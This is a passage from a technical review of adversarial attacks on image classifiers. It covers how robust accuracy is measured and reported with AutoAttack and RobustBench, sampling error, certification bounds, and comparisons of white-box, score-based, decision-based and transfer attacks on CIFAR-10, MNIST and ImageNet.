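On CIFAR-10, about 70% of HopSkipJump's examples were within 8/255 of the original images after 1,000 queries. At that success rate, a classifier's accuracy would fall from 95% to 28.5%. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same rate, so the same classifier would look far more robust if tested with that attack and a limit of 1,000 queries.

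### When the answers are noisy

Binary search relies on noise-free labels. Suppose the boundary is 30% of the way from the original to the current image, so the first query, at 50%, should return a wrong label. If noise makes it return the correct one, the search discards the half that contains the boundary and ends near 50%. The probes then start far inside the wrong-label region, where nearly all of them return +1 and give no direction.

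The probes tolerate noise better. If each label flips independently with probability p, the expected estimate keeps its direction, but its length is multiplied by 1 − 2p. When p is 20%, using about 2.8 times as many probes restores the lost accuracy. An attacker can also repeat each query of the binary search and take a majority vote. If the target answers correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 repeats is correct about 85% of the time. Repeating doesn't help exactly at the boundary, where both answers are equally likely.

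Region-based classification is a defence that labels random points around the input and takes a majority vote, so an image near the boundary can get different labels on different queries. This made HopSkipJump unstable until Chen and colleagues stopped its binary search earlier, by raising the stopping threshold θ to 0.01, about 220 times the usual L2 value for MNIST. The attack then converged slightly more slowly than on ordinary models, but with 2,000 queries it succeeded on 82% of images within an L∞ distance of 0.3 and on 93% within an L2 distance of 3.

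Rounding to an 8-bit image file is a problem for these probes, as it was for ZOO's. At a distance of 10 on ImageNet, the standard δ changes each pixel value by less than a millionth. Li and colleagues round each probe before sending it and compute the estimate from the rounded changes, so it uses the directions that were actually tested. The attacker still needs a larger δ, or most probes will be nearly the same file.

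## How is robust accuracy at a declared budget measured and reported?

Evaluators usually run several attacks at the same budget and count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. One attack may miss an adversarial example that another finds, so the result depends on which images each attack succeeds on as well as how many.

### The worst case for each image

Suppose a classifier labels 870 of 1,000 test images correctly. At the declared budget, attack A makes it mislabel 300 of those 870 images and attack B makes it mislabel 290, with 250 images in both groups. Robust accuracy would be 57% under attack A alone and 58% under attack B alone. At least one of the attacks succeeds on 300 + 290 − 250 = 340 images. That leaves 530 images labeled correctly under both attacks, so the robust accuracy is 53%.

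An evaluator needs the result for each image to calculate the combined robust accuracy. The separate totals only place it between 28%, if the attacks broke entirely different images, and 57%, if attack A broke every image that attack B did. Averaging the two results gives 57.5%, which is higher than the 57% for attack A alone. Croce and colleagues list such averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

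The attack success rate in this example is 340 out of 870, or 39.1%. Subtracting it from 100% gives 60.9%, which overstates robust accuracy by almost eight points. The success rate excludes the 130 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, while robust accuracy counts them as failures.

Ranking models by attack success rate instead of robust accuracy can also reverse their order. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a small five-layer network has 44.73% accuracy before attack and 32.64% after it, while a much larger WideResNet-28-10 has 89.69% and 59.53%. Of the images each network first classified correctly, the attacks succeed on 27.0% for the small network and 33.6% for the large one, so the small network looks harder to fool. Yet under attack it classifies only a little over half as many images correctly as the large one. Success rates are useful for comparing attacks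 on one model, where the denominator stays the same, but comparing models requires robust accuracy.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

With AutoAttack, Croce and Hein wanted to give evaluators a test that works without tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR loss | 9 | 100 iterations |
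| Targeted FAB | 9 | 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

An image that survives the whole test has withstood 1,900 iterations of gradient attack and 5,000 queries.

The targeted attacks make one run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class, but on ImageNet it covers only nine of 999. The attacks are limited this way partly because untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every class's score at each step, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes. The targeted version only compares the correct class with one other.

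Targeted attacks also left lower accuracy than untargeted attacks with five restarts in most comparisons on the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet: 35 of 36 for Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, and 29 of 32 for FAB. The untargeted versions usually did better on MNIST, but Croce and Hein still chose the targeted ones because Square Attack was stronger than either on that dataset.

The four attacks search in different ways, so a defence that stops one may not stop the others. Auto-PGD searches for any error within the budget, FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack uses no gradients. Two attacks that succeed on a similar number of images can also succeed on different ones. On one CIFAR-10 model, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 31.19% and all four together reduced it to 29.35%, although on most models combining them made much less difference.

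### Running the attacks as a cascade

RobustBench runs AutoAttack as a cascade, in which each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break. An example in the software's documentation, by Croce and colleagues, uses 50 CIFAR-10 images and only the two Auto-PGD attacks. The classifier labels 46 images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of them, which leaves 27, or 54%. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss then breaks one of those 27, so the final robust accuracy is 52%.

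Testing both attacks on all 46 images would take longer and give the same result, apart from random variation between runs. The cascade saves the most time on weak models, where few images reach the later attacks. Its counts do not show how strong each attack is. The DLR attack broke only one image here, but the cascade did not run it on the 19 that cross-entropy had already broken.

### What the 2020 tests found

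Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test over 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same input, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models, more than 30 for eight of those, and between one and seven for most of the others. For the one exception, AutoAttack found 52.84% robust accuracy, while the original paper found 52.81% using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

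The tests also changed the ranking of defences. Robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. For two later defences, it fell from the published 68.7% and 66.9% to 36.45% and 26.93% respectively, both below the older network's result. For one MNIST model, it fell from 64.25% to zero.

Stronger attacks may not explain all of the differences. Several papers had measured robust accuracy on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein retrained models from the released code when they could not get the originals. These two factors could explain a gap of a few points, but hardly one of 30.

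Croce and Hein changed the protocol for randomised models, which may label the same image differently on different runs. At each step, Auto-PGD averaged 20 gradients computed at the same point. Square Attack kept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs of the model, and ran for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000. They mostly left out FAB because the adversarial examples it finds lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo them. They tested six randomised models, three of them at two budgets. In seven of the nine tests, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure.

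### Which models RobustBench accepts

RobustBench applies this protocol to published models at the budgets given earlier, with the same L∞ budget for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues run the evaluation themselves instead of copying the figures reported in the models' papers. Each entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, though they may temporarily list a model as "unverified" if they don't have a copy.

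They exclude three kinds of defence because AutoAttack may fail against them even when adversarial examples exist:

- **Zero gradients.** Some models round their inputs to a few levels, so a small change usually has no effect on the output and gradient attacks have nothing to follow. Attackers can substitute a smooth function for the rounding when they compute gradients. This technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), has to be adapted to each defence.
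- **Randomness.** If the label varies between runs, robust accuracy itself needs a different definition. The noise also disturbs the attacker's gradients, and averaging over many runs does not always solve the problem.
- **Optimisation at test time.** Some models solve an optimisation problem for each input before they classify it. Backpropagation through that process is very slow or difficult, and attackers usually have to design special losses.

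Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but consider reliable figures more important than including every defence. Some excluded defences may be robust. Randomisation, for example, can help to prove a model's robustness.

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that meet the rules. It prints a warning if Square Attack, which is gradient-free, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack should rarely find many adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, so a larger drop suggests that the gradients are misleading.

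### Stronger attacks from outside

A fixed test also allows defenders to design models that resist its particular attacks. RobustBench therefore accepts results from other attacks, including adaptive ones, and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. Of the 98 robust models on its CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard, 16 have lower robust accuracy under another attack than under the fixed test. The difference is below 0.4 percentage points for 12 of them and more than two points for the other four. The remaining 82 models may include some that nobody has attacked further.

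These outside results determine which model ranks first. MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained network that removes small variations in its internal signals. On CIFAR-10, one MeanSparse model kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest on the leaderboard. Auto-PGD combined with BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the original network without MeanSparse. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, similar attacks reduced another MeanSparse model from 44.78% to 42.25%, also below its original network.

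*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack alone and puts MeanSparse first in all four L∞ and L2 categories, but MeanSparse leads none of them when attacks other than AutoAttack are also counted.

### The leading models

In the spring of 2026, the leading models on RobustBench were:

| Dataset and budget | Architecture | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
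|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | about 197 million | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. RobustBench does not list parameter counts, but the two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and relative width, which determine the count in the standard design. Swin-L is a transformer.

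*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) describes the leading CIFAR-10 L∞ model. No newer model seems to have displaced it by summer 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first, and Bunzel reported in July that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 leader with 300 million synthetic images, while the original training set has only 50,000. The CIFAR-100 leader was trained with 50 million synthetic images. RobustBench marks both models as using no extra data and mentions the synthetic images only in a note, probably because a generator trained on the original dataset brings in no new photographs. Filtering the leaderboard by its "extra data" column therefore groups these models with others trained only on the original images. On ImageNet, 29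 of the 30 robust models that Bunzel examined used no additional data.

Model size and training data both seem to affect robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-82-8, with about 79 million parameters, on 300 million synthetic images. It reached 71.59%, about two points less than their 366-million-parameter model. A larger WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million parameters but only 50 million synthetic images, reached 70.69%. The training methods differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. A 2020 paper provides a closer comparison, in which one architecture reached 65.87% with extra real images and 57.14% without them.

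### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Ranking models by robust accuracy alone does not account for differences in clean accuracy, so the top-ranked model is not always the best choice. On CIFAR-100, the third-ranked model combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Its robust accuracy is 41.80%, less than a point below the leader's, but its clean accuracy is 83.08%, almost eight points higher.

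Bunzel argues that papers should also report what an ordinary model of the same architecture achieves. On average, robust models had 7.6 points lower clean accuracy than comparable ordinary models in the CIFAR-10 L∞ category and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. These averages are rough because about half of the comparisons across all categories use a related architecture instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Bunzel says matching architectures isolates the effect of adversarial training, but many of the robust models were also trained on extra or synthetic images, which may have reduced the gap.

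### Sampling error

Robust accuracy would come out slightly differently on another sample of images. If it is p on N images, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / N )

At 70% robust accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.9 points with 10,000 images and ±2.8 points with 1,000. The cascade example used only 50 images, so its 52% result has an interval of about ±14 points. The same model's robust accuracy under all four attacks is 59.53% on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

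*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested models on 2,500 CIFAR images, a quarter of the set, and reports results about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. This difference is well within the sampling error, which is ±1.8 points at 70% accuracy. The paper also appears to have omitted FAB, and using fewer attacks can only raise the result. Its models can still be compared with one another because they were all tested on the same images, but its figures can't be reliably compared with the leaderboard's to a fraction of a point.

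When two models are tested on the same images, the significance of a gap in robust accuracy depends on how many images are robust on only one of them. The top two CIFAR-10 models are 0.61 points apart, or 61 images out of 10,000. If b images are robust only on the first model and c only on the second, then b − c is 61, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c). The lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if b + c is below about 970, roughly a tenth of the images.

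On ImageNet, the second-ranked model has 59.56% robust accuracy, 0.12 percentage points behind the leader. If the evaluation used 5,000 images, as in the documentation's example, the difference is six images, so the two are practically tied.

A larger test set reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the overestimate of robust accuracy that comes from a weak attack. A result of 68.7% on 10,000 images would have an interval of ±0.9 points, yet AutoAttack reduced one such published figure to 36.45%.

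### What a complete report includes

A submission to RobustBench includes the dataset, architecture, ε, clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy and the robust accuracy that the authors reported. It also states whether the model used additional data and how many forward passes it makes per prediction. A complete report of robust accuracy needs some further details:

- The full threat model, with the exact ε. Some models on the CIFAR leaderboards used 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.
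- Which test images the evaluator used and how many, along with any resizing or cropping.
- Clean accuracy on those same images.
- Robust accuracy over all attacks combined, with a 95% interval, and the denominator of any success rate.
- Each attack's software version, loss, iterations, restarts and queries, including any attack designed for this defence.
- The model's size and all extra training data, including synthetic images.
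- For a randomised model, the number of runs and how much the results varied.

If the authors publish the trained model and the result for each image, other researchers can add new attacks and calculate the combined robust accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 leader, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% (±0.9 points) robust accuracy on 10,000 test images. The robust accuracy is for AutoAttack with full access to the model and an L∞ budget of 8/255, where any wrong label counts as a success for the attack.

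### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certification gives a lower bound. One way to certify an image is to calculate the smallest value the margin could take within the budget. If that value is above zero, the image is certainly robust.

For the earlier linear classifier, the margin was 0.6 and an L∞ change of ε could reduce it by at most 3.5ε. With ε = 0.1, the margin stays at or above 0.25, so the label cannot change. Deep networks are harder to certify because errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer. Suppose two internal signals both equal x, where x can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the margin is the first signal minus the second plus 0.5. The margin is always 0.5, but a method that bounds each signal separately must allow for the first being 0 while the second is 1. It can only prove that the margin is at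 least −0.5, so it cannot certify the image even though the image is robust.

An image can resist every attack tried without being certified as robust. If a network still classifies 530 of 1,000 images correctly under attack, and a certification method proves 400 of them robust, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 53%. This gap tends to be widest when the network was not trained for certification.

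RobustBench still lists one network whose certified robust accuracy nearly matches its accuracy under AutoAttack. It is the five-layer CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier, which comes from a 2020 paper and was trained to make certification easier. At 8/255 in L∞, the two figures are 32.24% and 32.64%, so only 40 of the 10,000 images remain undecided. The tradeoff is a low clean accuracy of 44.73%. The leading model's robust accuracy of 73.71% is more than twice as high, but RobustBench lists no certified lower bound for it, so a future attack could still reduce that figure substantially.

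## Which attack finds most, and at what cost?

Attackers who have a model's weights usually find the most adversarial examples, though how much the weights help depends on the model, the norm and the perturbation budget. The table lists the main families of attack and the work each requires, in gradient steps (each a forward and a backward pass through a model) and queries (each a forward pass through the target).

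| Attack family | What the attacker needs | What the search optimises | Usual norms | Typical work per image | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Auto-PGD | Weights | Loss within ε | L∞, L2 | 20–100 gradient steps per run | Fails if the loss has a useless gradient |
| Carlini-Wagner | Weights | Size of the change plus a penalty | L0, L2, L∞ | Thousands of gradient steps | Slow |
| DDN, FMN, FAB | Weights | Size of the change | L2, and L∞ for FMN and FAB | 100–1,000 gradient steps | Overshoots when gradients are erratic |
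| AutoAttack | Weights | Worst case over four attacks | L∞, L2 | Up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries | Slow on robust models, and its settings are fixed |
| Transfer | A surrogate model | The surrogate's loss within ε | Mostly L∞ | 10–300 gradient steps on the surrogate | Depends on the surrogate, and rarely produces a chosen class |
| Score-based | Class scores | Margin within ε | L∞, L2 | Tens to thousands of queries | Much weaker than gradient attacks on robust ImageNet models |
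| Decision-based | Predicted labels | Size of the change | L2, L∞ | 1,000–20,000 queries | Changes are still large at low query limits |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so one step of Auto-PGD takes about as much as three queries. On an image that no attack breaks, Square Attack's 5,000 queries therefore take more computation than all 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD in AutoAttack. An evaluator who has the weights runs a query attack because it needs no gradients, not to save time.

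### The same network with and without its weights

Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with its own gradients and with gradients from two surrogates of the same architecture. One surrogate was an independent copy with the same adversarial training, and the other was trained normally. The target classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. The table gives its accuracy under L∞ attacks at 8/255.

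| Attack | Target's own gradients | Adversarially trained copy | Normally trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | – | – |
| PGD with Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | – |

Seven-step PGD lowered accuracy by 37.3 points with the target's own gradients, by 23.1 points with the adversarially trained copy and by 1.3 points with the normally trained copy. Accuracy was 64.2% under the attack from the adversarially trained copy and 45.8% under the strongest white-box attack. That 18.4-point gap overstates the benefit of access to the target's weights, because 4.2 points of it come from the white-box attack's 13 extra steps.

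The surrogate's training mattered more than access to the weights. The attacker lost 14.2 points by using the adversarially trained copy instead of the target, and another 21.8 by using the normally trained copy. A transfer test with only normally trained surrogates would have made this network look almost immune to attack.

The best loss also depended on the attacker's access. With the target's own gradients, 30 steps on the Carlini-Wagner loss left lower accuracy than seven-step PGD, but the resulting images transferred much worse. One likely reason is that the search stopped too close to the surrogate's decision boundary, as the Carlini-Wagner attack can. That may not fully explain the gap, because Mądry and colleagues also tried a high-confidence setting on MNIST, which pushes images further past the boundary, and it lowered the target's accuracy under transfer only from 97.0% to 96.4%.

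For a CIFAR-10 network from the same paper, Croce and Hein later measured 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their copy had a clean accuracy of 87.14%, not 87.3%, so it may not be the same trained network. The 1.8-point difference from 45.8% is therefore only a rough measure of how much further the stronger test lowers accuracy.

### AutoAttack's components on three models

Croce and Hein also report the accuracy that remained when each component of AutoAttack was run alone. The table compares Mądry's network with two defended CIFAR-10 models from 2020, one by Xiao and colleagues and one by Pang and colleagues. The budget was 0.031 for Xiao's model and 8/255 for the other two.

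| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

On Mądry's network, the accuracies measured under the three gradient attacks were within half a point of each other. A single 100-step run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy came within 0.71 points of the full test, which could take up to 1,800 more gradient steps and 5,000 queries. Square Attack was weaker, but it found 79% of the errors that the four attacks found together. It lowered accuracy by 34 points, while seven-step PGD examples transferred from the adversarially trained copy lowered it by 23. Class scores were therefore probably more useful to an attacker here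 than a well-matched surrogate.

On Xiao's model, Square Attack lowered accuracy almost 12 points further than the best gradient attack did, and FAB broke no images. The gradient attacks still broke some images that Square Attack missed, so accuracy under the combined attacks is lower than the 20.44% under Square Attack alone. The model's paper had reported 52.4%.

Pang's model almost completely resisted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss but had zero robust accuracy against targeted DLR or FAB. Its paper had reported robust accuracy of 31.4%. Square Attack left 35.82%, so an evaluator who ran only Square Attack and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have had no reason to doubt the published figure. Agreement between a gradient attack and a gradient-free one is therefore not enough to confirm that a model is robust.

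On 45 of the 49 deterministic models, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. FAB did so on 39, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on 21 and Square Attack on 17. On its worst model, targeted DLR left accuracy about 12 points higher than the best of the four attacks did, compared with 59 points for FAB on its worst model, 71 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy.

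Targeted DLR had an advantage in these counts because it ran nine times per image and cross-entropy only once. But the extra runs do not explain the result on Pang's model, where untargeted DLR reduced accuracy to 0.49% with five restarts.

### Square Attack against white-box attacks

Square Attack did best of the four components on MNIST. It left the lowest accuracy on eight of the nine models that Croce and Hein tested, and tied for the lowest on the ninth.

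Andriushchenko and colleagues had earlier compared Square Attack with the best white-box results on two adversarially trained MNIST networks, at an L∞ budget of 0.3. It reduced accuracy to 92.58% on the network trained with TRADES, below the previous lowest of 93.33%, and to 88.25% on Mądry's network, just above the lowest of 88.13%.

These results took up to a million queries per image, with up to 20,000 from each of 50 starts. In AutoAttack, 5,000 queries left accuracy at 92.97% and 88.56%. If the networks were the same, 200 times as many queries lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

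The gap was much wider when Andriushchenko and colleagues used L2 changes to attack Mądry's MNIST network, which had been trained against L∞ changes. The query attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the network's accuracy under each attack.

| L2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | Bandits | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 80.1% | 87.6% | 16.7% |
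| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 32.4% | 75.8% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 12.5% | 58.1% | 0.6% |

Mądry and colleagues tested the network with PGD and concluded that its accuracy was still quite good at an L2 budget of 4.5. Square Attack later reduced its accuracy to 0.6% at a budget of 3.0. A larger budget cannot raise that figure, so the network has almost no robustness at 4.5.

The ranking of the other attacks changes with the budget. At a budget of 2.0, the bandit attack was slightly weaker than a single run of PGD, but at 2.5 it was stronger than PGD with 100 starts.

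SignHunter failed at every budget because its L2 version changes all pixels by the same amount. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an L2 budget of 3.0 allows each to change by 3.0/√784, or about 0.107. The network was trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3, nearly three times as large. A good L2 attack on this network has to make larger changes to fewer pixels.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defences that restrain a network's logits during training. On the MNIST version of logit squeezing, PGD left 70.6% accuracy with one start and 5.0% with 10,000 starts, while one run of Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries left 2.6%. On the CIFAR-10 version, Square Attack left 7.2%, compared with 27.0% for PGD with one start and 1.7% with 100 starts. Square Attack can replace thousands of PGD restarts, but it does not always find as many adversarial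 examples.

### How the norm and the budget change the ranking

In AutoAttack, how Square Attack compares with the gradient attacks depends on the dataset and norm. The MNIST network in this table is Mądry's, and the others are from Engstrom and colleagues (2019). The last column gives Square Attack's share of the errors found by all four attacks, calculated from Croce and Hein's results.

| Dataset and budget | Clean | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | All four | Square Attack's share |
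|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 98.53% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.03% | 49.32% | 58.12% | 49.25% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 90.83% | 69.24% | 80.92% | 69.24% | 46% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 27.6% | 46% |
| ImageNet, L2 3 | 55.3% | 28.3% | 46.6% | 28.3% | 32% |

Square Attack found a smaller share in L2 than in L∞ on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also found a smaller share on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 in each norm, as expected when it has to search many more pixel values with 5,000 queries. The budgets and networks also differ between rows, so the table doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

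A large perturbation budget can hide differences between attacks. *BlackboxBench* ran score-based attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network at several L∞ budgets. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other attack on 100%. At 1/255, the highest success rate was 31%.

The benchmark reports that four attacks with a surrogate (MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack) did better than the others at every budget, but its figures do not support this at the smallest budget, 1/255. Square Attack, which has no surrogate, reached 31% there, the same as MCG.

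The perturbation budget matters for transfer attacks too. DRA, which fine-tunes its surrogate, and several feature attacks led at large budgets but lost more effectiveness than the others when the budget shrank. Their perturbations have to add visible features of another class, which requires a larger change to the input than raising the loss does.

### How the target and the goal change the cost

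Square Attack made an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify every image, using an average of 73 queries at an L∞ budget of 0.05. On the adversarially trained ImageNet network in the last table, Square Attack with 5,000 queries succeeded on only 26% of the images the network had first classified correctly, while Auto-PGD succeeded on 56%. The budget there was about a third as large, so adversarial training accounts for only part of the difference in Square Attack's success between the two networks.

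The target model's architecture also affects how many queries an attack needs. *BlackboxBench* divided each attack's average number of queries by its success rate, so a higher value means a harder target. For most attacks, the newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception-v3 was about as hard as the newer models for some attacks, including Sign-OPT and the bandit attack.

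The benchmark's explanation is that the newer models have simpler, less fragmented decision boundaries. Its evidence is a set of pictures, each showing the labels on a plane through three images. Each plane is a very small part of a space with 150,528 dimensions.

Targeted attacks can take many times more queries than untargeted ones. *Back in Black*, a 2021 survey that compiles published results for 20 black-box attacks, includes two surrogate-assisted attacks on a ResNet-34 at an L∞ budget of 0.05. P-RGF averaged 328 queries to produce any wrong label and 5,498 to produce a chosen one. TREMBA, which searches a compact space learned with the help of another model, averaged 27 and 443. Both attacks needed 16 to 17 times as many queries for a chosen label, but still succeeded on at least 98% of images.

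The choice of test images seems to matter less for rankings. *BlackboxBench* repeated its ImageNet tests on five random sets of 1,000 images, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Individual images varied widely in difficulty, and some were hard for every attack.

### Scores against labels

A fair comparison of score-based and decision-based attacks needs the same model, images, budget ε and query limit. *BlackboxBench* tested 16 score-based and 13 decision-based attacks on the same ResNet-50, but its query curves show the success rate for score-based attacks and, for decision-based attacks, the mean squared error between the original and altered images while every image remains misclassified. These curves can rank attacks within each family but cannot show how many extra queries an attacker needs when the target does not return scores.

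For untargeted L∞ attacks on Inception-v3, *Back in Black* names RayS as the best decision-based attack, with 98.9% success and an average of 748 queries. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, reached 99.7% with an average of 197. These figures suggest that an attack needs roughly 3.8 times as many queries when the scores are hidden. The two results come from separate papers, which may have used different images and query limits, so the true factor could be quite different.

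With enough queries, an attacker who sees only labels can find about as many adversarial examples as one who sees scores. In the tests described earlier, HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, left Mądry's MNIST network with 87.58% accuracy after 50,000 queries per image. Square Attack, which uses scores, left it with 88.56% in AutoAttack after 5,000. The difference in accuracy is within the sampling error of the HopSkipJump test, so on this network, lacking scores mainly meant that the attacker needed more queries.

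The choice of decision-based attack matters more at low query limits. In *BlackboxBench*, the error fell fastest for CISA, which uses a surrogate. RayS and the sign flip attack also reached low error with few queries. QEBA and two later attacks built on the same framework, NonLinear-BA and PSBA, improved at similar rates. Sign-OPT and Opt Attack still had large errors after many queries. In untargeted L∞ attacks, random search generally needed fewer queries than gradient estimation.

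### Unfair comparisons between black-box attacks

*BlackboxBench* ranks MCG first among score-based attacks and CISA first among decision-based attacks, but both use a surrogate model, which gives them information that other attacks in the same ranking may lack. The benchmark has a separate category for score-based attacks that use a surrogate but not for decision-based ones, so it lists CISA with HopSkipJump and QEBA under gradient estimation. For an attacker without a surrogate, the random-search results are more relevant. Square Attack came first among the score-based attacks in that group, and RayS came first among the decision-based ones.

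Surrogate-assisted attacks do not always outperform purely query-based ones, despite their extra information. *BlackboxBench* ranks P-RGF above Square Attack, but *Back in Black* reports better results for Square Attack. On a ResNet-50 at an L∞ budget of 0.05, P-RGF succeeded on 99.6% of images with an average of 388 queries, compared with 100% and 73 queries for Square Attack. On Inception-v3, P-RGF needed 812 queries and Square Attack 197. Differences in the surrogate, the code and the test images could all contribute to this disagreement. A paper that reports a surrogate-assisted result should therefore name the surrogate and include results for the same attack without it.

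Papers can also define success differently. *Back in Black* proposes three yes-or-no questions for any published rate: whether success requires a wrong label, whether the attack must stay within a query limit, and whether the change must stay within ε. As an example, it compares ZO-ADMM's reported 100% success rate on Inception-v3 with Square Attack's 92.2% in L2. ZO-ADMM's rate includes any misclassified image, however large the change, while Square Attack's includes only those whose change stayed within ε.

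The survey's own entries also need checking. It lists ZO-ADMM's success rate as 98% in a table and 100% in the text. It classifies Square Attack as having no query limit, although Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image. It also gives that attack's success rate as 92.2%, but their failure rate of 7.1% implies 92.9%.

Some papers on decision-based attacks report only the median size of the change. If the median includes failures, half the images have an adversarial example within that distance, but this gives only one point on the curve of success against ε. *Back in Black* therefore goes too far when it objects that a median gives no information about the share of images that an attack fools.

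Starting points can distort query counts. In its per-image query records, *BlackboxBench* left out images for which a decision-based attack found no misclassified starting image, but recorded zero queries when a score-based attack failed to start. Comparing averages from the two sets of records would make the score-based attacks appear to use fewer queries than they did. An evaluator can avoid this by giving every decision-based attack the same starting images, counting the queries used to find them, and attacking only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

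### Which attack to run

When the evaluator has the model's weights, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR is the best single attack for a first estimate, since it had the mildest failures across Croce and Hein's models. For a published figure, the evaluator should run all of AutoAttack. The extra attacks may change the result by less than a point on an adversarially trained network, but on a model like Xiao's, leaving out Square Attack would substantially overstate robustness. If the component attacks disagree widely, the next step is an adaptive attack. For finding the smallest L2 change to each image, DDN is fast and accurate on models with ordinary gradients.

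When the attacker can see class scores, Square Attack is the natural starting point because it needs no surrogate and hardly any tuning, and it led its category in *BlackboxBench*. An attacker who also has a suitable surrogate can try MCG or P-RGF, especially when queries are limited. On adversarially trained ImageNet models, a failed Square Attack is weak evidence of robustness, since gradient attacks succeeded on about twice as many images.

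When the attacker sees only predicted labels, RayS suits untargeted L∞ attacks, where both *BlackboxBench* and *Back in Black* rank it highly. For L2 or targeted attacks, HopSkipJump is a well-tested baseline, and QEBA finds small perturbations with fewer queries. CISA is worth adding if a surrogate model is available. The evaluator should fix the query limit before comparing them.

An attacker who gets no answers from the target has to rely on transfer, preferably from several surrogates with different architectures. If the target may be adversarially trained, at least one surrogate should be too, because adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained copy of Mądry's network lowered its accuracy by 23 points, compared with about one point for examples made on an ordinary copy. An evaluator who has the weights should never use a transfer result in place of a white-box test.

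## Why do attacks miss adversarial examples that exist?

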